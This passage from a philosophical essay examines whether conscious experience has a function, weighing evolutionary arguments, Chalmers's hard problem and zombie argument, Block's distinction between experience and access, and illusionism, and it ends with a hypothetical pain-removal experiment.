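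Mikhalevich shows that the first account does not imply that experience is an adaptation. Suppose some quirk of development made every feather blue. Every wing would then be blue, but birds would fly just as well with red feathers, so blueness would not have been selected for flight. Similarly, valence might always be felt without the feeling contributing to what valence does.

If valence and experience are separate, the answer depends on how they are connected. If valence simply causes experience, experience looks like a by-product. If both contribute to choosing an action, they could belong to one adaptation. Experience could also have started as a by-product and become useful later, but only if it has effects, which epiphenomenalism denies.

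### What can evolution confirm?

De Weerd and Dung do not object to using evolution to think of a hypothesis, but they distinguish this from using it to show that the hypothesis is true. They argue against what they call evolution-first approaches, which treat evolutionary reasoning as basic evidence about consciousness, independent of what researchers learn from living people and animals.

Their main example is the philosopher Walter Veit. During the Cambrian, animals acquired more ways to act and so faced harder trade-offs over their lives. For example, a predator may have to work out how best to steal a young bird from its nest. Veit calls the problem of handling these trade-offs pathological complexity, and argues that conscious pleasure and pain evolved to deal with it by giving animals a common currency for comparing actions.

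De Weerd and Dung reply that this would show at most that animals needed valence, not that they needed to feel it. Veit accepts that an unconscious system could in principle do the job but thinks a conscious one is more efficient. De Weerd and Dung say that Veit gives no evidence of this and that the fossils can't provide any.

They also point out that it is easy to invent a different story. Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that consciousness helps animals understand their own minds and so predict what others will do. That would be useful too, but it would make self-awareness fundamental instead of pleasure and pain. Both stories are plausible, so we can't use plausibility to decide which is true.

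Fossils can't easily refute such stories either. Veit says that animals with rich senses but very little ability to evaluate things would count against the theory, which does not allow sensory experience without feelings of good and bad. De Weerd and Dung answer that these animals might process sights and sounds unconsciously, which would be consistent with the theory. Researchers would need some other way to find out whether the animals were conscious before they could use them to test it.

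De Weerd and Dung name Merker among the theorists who may be taking an evolution-first approach, because he argues from the problems that movement creates for animals. He also cites evidence from brain surgery and from children born without most of the cortex. But his explanation of what experience is for rests largely on the problems of movement, and it likewise doesn't show why an animal that weighs its needs would also feel them.

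De Weerd and Dung think evidence could close this gap, though critics might disagree. They suggest looking for a brain mechanism that is especially important for making trade-offs, then checking whether it responds differently to things people perceive consciously and unconsciously. Such a test would provide better evidence than an evolutionary story, but researchers would still have to separate experience from access.

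Evolution can then help in a secondary way. Suppose researchers established that two species were conscious, that their common ancestor was not, and that consciousness had the same function in both. De Weerd and Dung say this would be tentative evidence that consciousness has that function wherever it occurs. If the function were settling conflicts, the finding would strengthen the arbiter theories. Even then, the same kind of arbitration might have evolved twice and produced consciousness as a by-product both times.

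### Using evolution to narrow the options

Lacalli, in *The function(s) of consciousness* (2024), expects more from evolutionary reasoning. Conscious animals have many distinct experiences, such as different smells and feelings. One or two lucky mutations are very unlikely to have produced this variety, though they might have turned an unconscious pathway into a conscious one. Lacalli infers that natural selection shaped the circuits behind each experience over many generations, and that it could do so only because the experiences affected behaviour. If so, epiphenomenalism is false, and early experience must have performed some task better than the available alternatives.

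The first part of this argument is persuasive, since complex circuits rarely appear all at once. The second is open to an objection based on Sober's distinction. Selection could have shaped the circuits for smell and fear because they made animals do different things, and the differences in experience could have followed from the differences in circuitry. Lacalli's argument rules out a single accident as the source of the variety, but the variety could still be a by-product of something useful.

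Lacalli then tries to work out what the first experiences did, which should be easier than explaining everything human consciousness does today. Saying that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible is too general, because unconscious mechanisms could do that as well. But an animal needs information about its past to change its behaviour sensibly within its own lifetime. Lacalli concludes that experience probably first evolved to let memories influence an animal's motives.

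In this proposal, an early mammal looking for food notices a smell that it has met before in a dangerous situation. The smell brings back a feeling of fear, and the brain links that feeling with the animal's location. When the animal returns to the same place, it feels afraid again and slows down, which gives it time to take in more information. Eventually its mental map of the area also includes which places are dangerous, so the animal can choose safer routes.

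Here the need for food conflicts with the need for safety. The animal has already begun to approach the food, perhaps unconsciously, when fear holds it back or changes its direction, so the feeling does not decide between the two options in advance. In Lacalli's account, as in Earl's, experience influences actions that unconscious processes start.

Lacalli admits that an unconscious mechanism might control the animal just as well, and that it takes something of a leap of faith to suppose otherwise. Consciousness might help because conscious feelings are better labels for retrieving memories, or because a memory influences motivation more when it becomes conscious. Lacalli doesn't choose between these possibilities but suggests that research on how the brain stores and recalls memories could settle the matter.

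Lacalli also asks why consciousness later took on a wider role, and suggests that it may reduce the wiring the brain needs. One conscious signal might reach many parts of the brain without a separate connection to each, much as a radio broadcast reaches many listeners without telephone lines. But nobody knows how neurons would receive such a signal, so Lacalli can't estimate what resources it would require. If the signal turned out to be an electrical field that unconscious processes can use just as well, needing less wiring would not explain why the signal is felt.

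## Why could the same arbitration not happen without experience?

Even if one conscious signal saved the brain a great deal of wiring, as Lacalli suggests, we could still ask why the signal feels like anything. The same question arises for every theory in which experience settles conflicts, and it is clearest when a machine settles them.

Suppose a small drone's pressure sensor puts its height at 50 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre, while its satellite receiver puts it at 54 metres, with a typical error of 3. A few lines of code can weight each reading by its reliability, which is roughly what people do when they combine sight with touch. The pressure sensor gets a weight of 0.9 and the receiver 0.1, so the program estimates 50.4 metres, with a typical error of about 0.95 metres. The programmer can add a check that ignores one reading if the two are too far apart, and a score that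 weighs a low battery against an unfinished delivery. The drone can then resolve conflicts between signals and between goals, yet hardly anyone would think it felt anything.

A programmer can describe the job of settling conflicts between the drone's sensors, and every line of code that does it, without mentioning experience. This doesn't prove that a brain could do without experience, because the drone's conflicts are simple and brains may settle theirs differently.

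### What an account of arbitration leaves open

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, argues that the same is true of functions in general. Applied to the arbiter theories, the argument runs as follows:

1. An arbiter theory explains how a creature performs a function, such as weighing a burn against a meal.
2. To explain how a creature performs a function, it is enough to describe a mechanism that performs it.
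3. A description of the mechanism can be complete without saying that the creature feels anything.
4. So even when the theory has explained the function, the question of why performing it feels like something remains open.

Chalmers uses "function" to mean any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not natural selection favoured it. He calls the problem of explaining such roles "easy", though he expects the details to take a century or two. His list of easy problems includes how a brain integrates information, focuses attention and deliberately controls behaviour. The arbiter theories try to explain much the same abilities.

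Chalmers contrasts experience with genes. To be a gene is just to store and pass on hereditary information, so someone who accepts a full account of how DNA does this but asks why DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". Someone who accepts a full account of how a person's brain integrates information but asks why the person experiences it doesn't seem to be making the same mistake.

Chalmers applies this to an early theory by Crick and Koch, in which neurons that represent the colour and shape of one object fire in step, 35 to 75 times a second. This might explain how the brain joins the two features, but not why joining them should feel like anything. Baars can say that people experience what is in the workspace because it is available throughout the brain, but that leaves open why availability should produce experience. Chalmers thinks chaotic dynamics or quantum mechanics would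 not help either, because they raise the same question.

The argument leaves open the possibility that experience has a function. Chalmers allows that it may have an important one, and even that explaining some function might happen to reveal why experience exists. A theorist can accept all four steps and still believe that pain helps the carrier decide whether to drop the dish, but can't then use that decision to explain why the carrier feels pain. Opponents mostly attack the third step, arguing that a complete description of the mechanism might already describe the experience in other words.

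### Crediting experience with the work of access

Block raises the prior question of whether experience performs the function at all. He argues that theorists often credit experience with what access does, as the psychologist Tony Marcel and others did with the thirsty blindsight patient, who had lost both. According to Block, Baars argued similarly for eighteen functions of consciousness, based on what people can no longer do when they lose it.

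In such cases, the loss of experience might have caused the loss of access, or the reverse, or something else might have caused both. Block calls the first possibility "a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy", but it is a fallacy to adopt it without noticing the other two.

He makes the same objection to an argument by the philosopher John Searle about people who had minor epileptic seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano. They carried on mechanically, and Penfield described them as unconscious. Searle concluded that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. But one of these people threaded his way through a crowd, so he presumably saw the people he was avoiding. The patients had clearly lost the ability to make new plans and decisions, which has to do with access.

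Block adds that removing part of a complex system can have effects unrelated to that part's function. He imagines Martians who vaporise a drinking fountain in the Pentagon. People leave their offices to look at the burst pipes, and the Martians wrongly conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

Block's charge applies to much of the evidence for the arbiter theories. When a masked symbol fails to guide a choice, the person has lost access to the symbol as well as any experience of it. In the hot dish example, the carrier feels both urges but also has access to them, and can describe them and reason about them, so the example doesn't show whether the experience or the access helps to settle the conflict.

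Block thinks the argument from blindsight is partly right. Nobody seems to have found a real superblindsighter, a person who could freely use visual information without any visual experience. This suggests that experience and access are closely related, and perhaps that experience is how access works in human beings. But Block also describes a possible arrangement in which information first reaches the systems that control action and only then becomes an experience. If the brain works like that, experience and access would still normally occur together, but experience would do nothing to control action.

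### Creatures that do everything and feel nothing

Philosophers sharpen Chalmers's question by imagining zombies, which are exact physical duplicates of people but have no experience. A zombie carrying the hot dish would wince, say that it hurt, hesitate and hold on for the sake of the dinner. This is a much stranger idea than a drone that feels nothing. Many people who think a machine could behave like a person without feeling anything would deny that an exact physical copy of a person could.

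Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out an argument from zombies:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, and Chalmers thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. "Possible" here means only that there could have been a world with zombies, perhaps with different laws. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained the idea by imagining God creating everything physical. If God then had to do more to give people experiences, those experiences are something more than the physical world.

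The second step is the most contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains that whether it holds depends on what "conceivable" means. Someone can understand what a circle and a fraction are without knowing that no fraction exactly equals a circle's circumference divided by its diameter. That person can, in a loose sense, conceive of such a fraction, even though it is impossible. In this loose sense, the first step is easy to accept but the second is false. If "conceivable" instead means that no amount of reasoning could rule zombies out, the second step is more plausible, but it is harder to be sure of the first. Dennett thinks that people who find zombies conceivable haven't imagined them thoroughly enough. In his view, they would have to imagine a creature with all of a person's abilities to handle information, and then explain what was missing.

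Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but not that they are possible. They compare zombies with water that is not H2O. People could imagine such water before chemists discovered what water was made of, but if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that these people were imagining something possible, another liquid that looked and behaved like water, but describing it wrongly. He also argues that anyone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H2O, but not that anyone had experiences.

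The philosopher Keith Frankish reverses the zombie argument with "anti-zombies", duplicates of people that are conscious because of their physical make-up alone. Anti-zombies also seem conceivable. But if they are possible, zombies are not, because the same physical facts can't both be enough for consciousness and not be enough. Chalmers's best reply is to deny that anti-zombies are really conceivable. That reply accepts that something can seem conceivable without being so, and physicalists can say the same about zombies.

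The question of why arbitration feels like something arises whichever side of this dispute is right. The philosopher Joseph Levine thinks that even if zombies were impossible, we still couldn't explain how experience is related to the brain. If zombies are possible, the arbiter theories have a further problem, because a zombie's brain settles all its conflicts through physical causes alone. If physical causes are also enough in our world, experience seems to play no part in settling conflicts.

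The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger argued in 1995 that there was no credible story about why creatures with experience should have outcompeted equally intelligent zombies. Chalmers suggests that basic laws may connect certain physical processes with experience, so animals that evolved those processes would have had experience automatically. This would explain why zombies did not evolve, but it doesn't give experience a role in settling conflicts.

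### Natural selection used what was available

Morsella thinks natural selection happened to favour conscious states, although other devices could have done the same work, since evolution often solves problems in ways an engineer would not choose. Similarly, a clock can run on a spring or on a battery and a quartz crystal. We can explain why an old clock has a spring by saying that the maker used it to drive the hands, without having to show that a battery would have failed.

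Experience could have evolved without being indispensable. Lacalli suggests at one point that to explain why brains do not operate "in the dark", we would have to find a task that consciousness performs better than any possible unconscious mechanism, which he admits may be impossible. But as he recognises elsewhere in the same paper, natural selection compares only the alternatives that actually occur in a population, so a mechanism that would have worked just as well but never arose would not have stopped experience from spreading.

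The answer is weaker as a response to Chalmers. We can see how a spring drives the hands of a clock, so the only remaining question is why the maker chose it. But we don't know that the feeling of pain, rather than the brain activity that goes with it, helps to control a person's grip on the dish. Morsella avoids this problem by describing conscious states as physical events. If they are, they can move muscles as other physical events do. But this assumes that the feeling is nothing more than the brain activity, which is part of the dispute. Even if he is right, evolutionary history explains why human brains contain this kind of physical event, but not why such events feel like anything.

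### Experience as the arbitration itself

Other physicalists reply that Chalmers is asking the wrong question. *Function and Phenomenology* objects to his asking why experience accompanies the brain's functions, because one thing can accompany another only if they are different. If feeling the burn and wanting the dinner together are the same thing as a certain process of weighing the burn against the dinner, that process could not happen without the feeling.

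Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, likewise allows that experience and access may be the same thing in the brain, as water and H2O are the same substance. If so, theorists who said that experience has the function of access would be right about that, although their argument from blindsight would still be bad.

A theorist who takes this line has to decide what experience is identical to. If it is the function of settling conflicts, then anything that settles them has experience, including the drone and the few neurons that let a nematode weigh food against harm. To avoid this conclusion, the theorist has to specify a more demanding function and explain why that one is experience. If experience is instead the particular activity that settles conflicts in human brains, the drone need not feel anything. But then something else could settle the same conflicts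 without experience, and settling them is not what makes the activity an experience.

Chalmers objects to both versions. He thinks that once we know how H2O behaves, we can see why a liquid made of it fills lakes and freezes in winter, so identifying it with water is not arbitrary. No description of the brain shows us in the same way that its activity is pain, so we would have to accept that identity without being able to derive it from anything more basic. In other sciences, he says, only the fundamental laws of physics are accepted in this way, so it would be better to recognise a new law that connects brain activity and experience as two different things.

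Some physicalists answer that identities never need explaining. Others deny that even the facts about water follow from the physical facts alone. A third answer, from the philosopher Brian Loar, is that the gap lies in our concepts. We recognise our own pain from the inside but think about neurons through a theory, so the two seem different even if they are the same thing. This would explain why the identity surprises us, but not which brain process is identical to pain. Researchers would need more evidence to identify that process than the fact that it occurs together with pain.

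### The further question as an illusion

Dennett and Frankish offer a more radical reply, which Frankish calls illusionism. They argue that people's experiences do not have the special private qualities that philosophers describe, but that the brain leads people to believe otherwise. On this view, we should ask how the brain produces this belief instead of how it produces the qualities.

An illusionist can still say that the carrier is in pain. On this view, the pain consists of everything the burn makes the carrier do, want, remember and believe, including the belief that the pain has an indescribable awfulness. Once we have explained all of this, nothing is left to explain. This suits the arbiter theories well, because they could then explain experience by explaining what it does. They would only have to add an account of why people become so convinced that there is more to it.

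The obvious objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. Two lines can look unequal when they are equal, but if someone seems to themselves to be in agony, it is hard to see how that would differ from real agony. Illusionists reply that "seems" here refers to what the person's brain represents and what the person is inclined to believe, not to a further experience. This makes their view consistent, but few people in pain will find it convincing.

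Chalmers accepts that a full explanation of why people talk about their experiences might remove our reason for believing in other people's experiences. He thinks we would still have reason to believe in our own, because we don't infer them from what we hear ourselves say. He also argues that some arguments for illusionism assume what they are meant to prove. For example, the claim that we don't need private qualities to explain behaviour counts against those qualities only if behaviour is all we have to explain. Illusionists count Chalmers's confidence among the things that need explaining. Chalmers says most philosophers and scientists agree with him, but a convincing illusion of experience would also make most people think experience was real.

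### Would a proven function refute zombies?

A zombie, by definition, behaves exactly like a conscious animal but has no experience. Fitch and colleagues argue that zombies could not exist if experience has a function of its own. They give the example of an animal that injures itself and later avoids the place where it happened. If the animal has to feel pain to learn this, a creature without feelings might cry out when injured but would not learn to stay away, so it would behave differently from a conscious animal.

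A philosophical zombie has the same brain as its conscious twin and is supposed to do the same things, so a creature that failed to learn would not be one. Someone who thinks zombies are possible can say that the brain activity associated with pain causes the learning, and that a zombie would have that activity too. To prove this wrong, researchers would have to show that the feeling contributed something that the brain activity alone did not. Showing that animals learn better when they feel pain would not be enough.

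Showing that experience affects behavior would refute epiphenomenalism, but someone could still hold that zombies are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who believe zombies are possible can hold that experience affects the body in our world, while purely physical causes would produce the same movements in some other possible world. This position is uncomfortable because it means that physics can't fully explain what happens in our brains, and there is little evidence for that. Still, it shows that proving experience has a function would not prove that experience is physical.

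Fitch and colleagues concede that their reply could seem to beg the question. But they think that accepting the zombie argument would be giving up too soon, and they compare experience with life. People once thought that no material process could explain living things, so living things had to contain a divine spark or vital force. The mystery of life went away as biologists gradually explained reproduction, growth and metabolism.

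Chalmers replies that the vitalists, who believed in this force, doubted that any physical mechanism could do what living things do. Biologists proved them wrong by finding mechanisms that could. Chalmers's doubt is different, because he already accepts that physical mechanisms can do everything the brain does. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad, although a vitalist, thought that being alive meant nothing more than behaving in certain ways, but he did not think the same about consciousness.

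The reply is good on the history, but Fitch and colleagues also argue that scientists often come to understand a concept properly only while investigating it, as happened with temperature and the gene. Chalmers says that explaining functions does not explain experience, and that no discovery in neuroscience will change this. He may be right about people's current concept of experience, but it is harder to predict whether they will still separate functions from feelings in the same way after another century of research.

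### Two doubts about looking for a function

In a November 2025 essay that he credits to himself and ChatGPT, Harnad argues that Fitch and colleagues and nearly all their contributors assume feeling instead of explaining it. He distinguishes the question of which creatures feel from the hard problem of why they feel. Behaviour and brain activity can provide evidence about which creatures feel, but he thinks the contributors treat that evidence as if it also explained why.

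Harnad goes through the contributions one by one. For example, Andrews and Miller propose that feeling evolved to help animals coordinate with one another, but do not show that unfelt signals would have failed. Crystal argues that rats remember what happened, where and when, and infers from this that they experience their memories somewhat as people do. Harnad replies that a brain could replay past events without experiencing them.

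The criticism correctly describes what these theories leave out, but it is less fair in treating the theorists as confused. Klein and Barron openly assume that certain brain structures produce experience, and Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could send the same signals. Fitch and colleagues say that both what experience does and what it is like need explaining. Harnad grants that feeling surely plays a part in learning and decision-making. But his own argument gives him little reason to be sure, because if nobody has shown that an unfelt mechanism would have failed, it is hard to know that the feeling itself helps.

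Lacalli cites a 2016 work by the psychologist Susan Blackmore for the stronger claim that consciousness has no function. This could mean that experience exists but has no effects. It could also mean that experience as people usually imagine it is an illusion. In that case, the brain processes that people call conscious could still settle conflicts and do other useful things, but experience would not be a separate ingredient with its own function.

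Lacalli rejects the idea that consciousness has no function, which he considers unhelpful to researchers and unlikely on evolutionary grounds. But an unhelpful idea can still be true. His evolutionary objection depends on his argument that the variety of experiences must have been useful, and by-products can also be varied. Morsella asks people who think experience has no effect to explain why it seems to occur only with activity in nervous systems, and not with fermentation or combustion. That demand is reasonable, but it also applies to people who think experience settles conflicts, because much nervous activity settles conflicts without any apparent experience.

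### What an experiment could decide

Suppose researchers could use a magnetic pulse, as Morsella once imagined, to remove the experience of pain for a moment while the hands and the nerves in the skin still worked. They ask people to carry hot dishes. Normally, people hold on longer when the dinner is worth more and let go sooner when the burn is worse. During the pulse, they stop balancing the two and hold on. This result would be better evidence for an arbiter theory than any researchers have now. The table shows how people with different views of experience could explain it.

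| View | What it assumes | Explanation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is a physical process | The feeling and some brain activity are one thing | The pulse stopped that activity, which was the pain |
| Illusionism | Pain has no private quality beyond what the brain does and represents | The pulse stopped the weighing and the belief that it hurt |
| Epiphenomenalism | Brain activity causes the feeling, which causes nothing | The pulse stopped activity that both did the weighing and caused the pain |
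| Experience is non-physical and affects the body | Physics leaves out some causes of movement | The pulse removed the pain, which had been helping to control the hands |

Morsella's appeal to evolutionary history does not have a separate row because it depends on either the first view or the last. All four views predict the same movements. They disagree about how the feeling is related to the brain activity, and the pulse removes both, so repeating the experiment with more people or hotter dishes would not help to choose between the views.

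If people could weigh the burn against the dinner just as well without feeling pain, that would count heavily against the claim that they need to feel pain to do so. An experiment can therefore refute an arbiter theory, but it would not show which view of experience is right. A physicalist could identify pain with brain activity other than the activity that does the weighing, and an epiphenomenalist would conclude that some other activity causes the pain.

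The researchers would also have to know that the pain had gone, and they could find out only by asking people or watching what they did. If the pulse left the pain intact but cut it off from speech, memory and decision, people would say they felt nothing, and the results would be the same as if the pain had gone.
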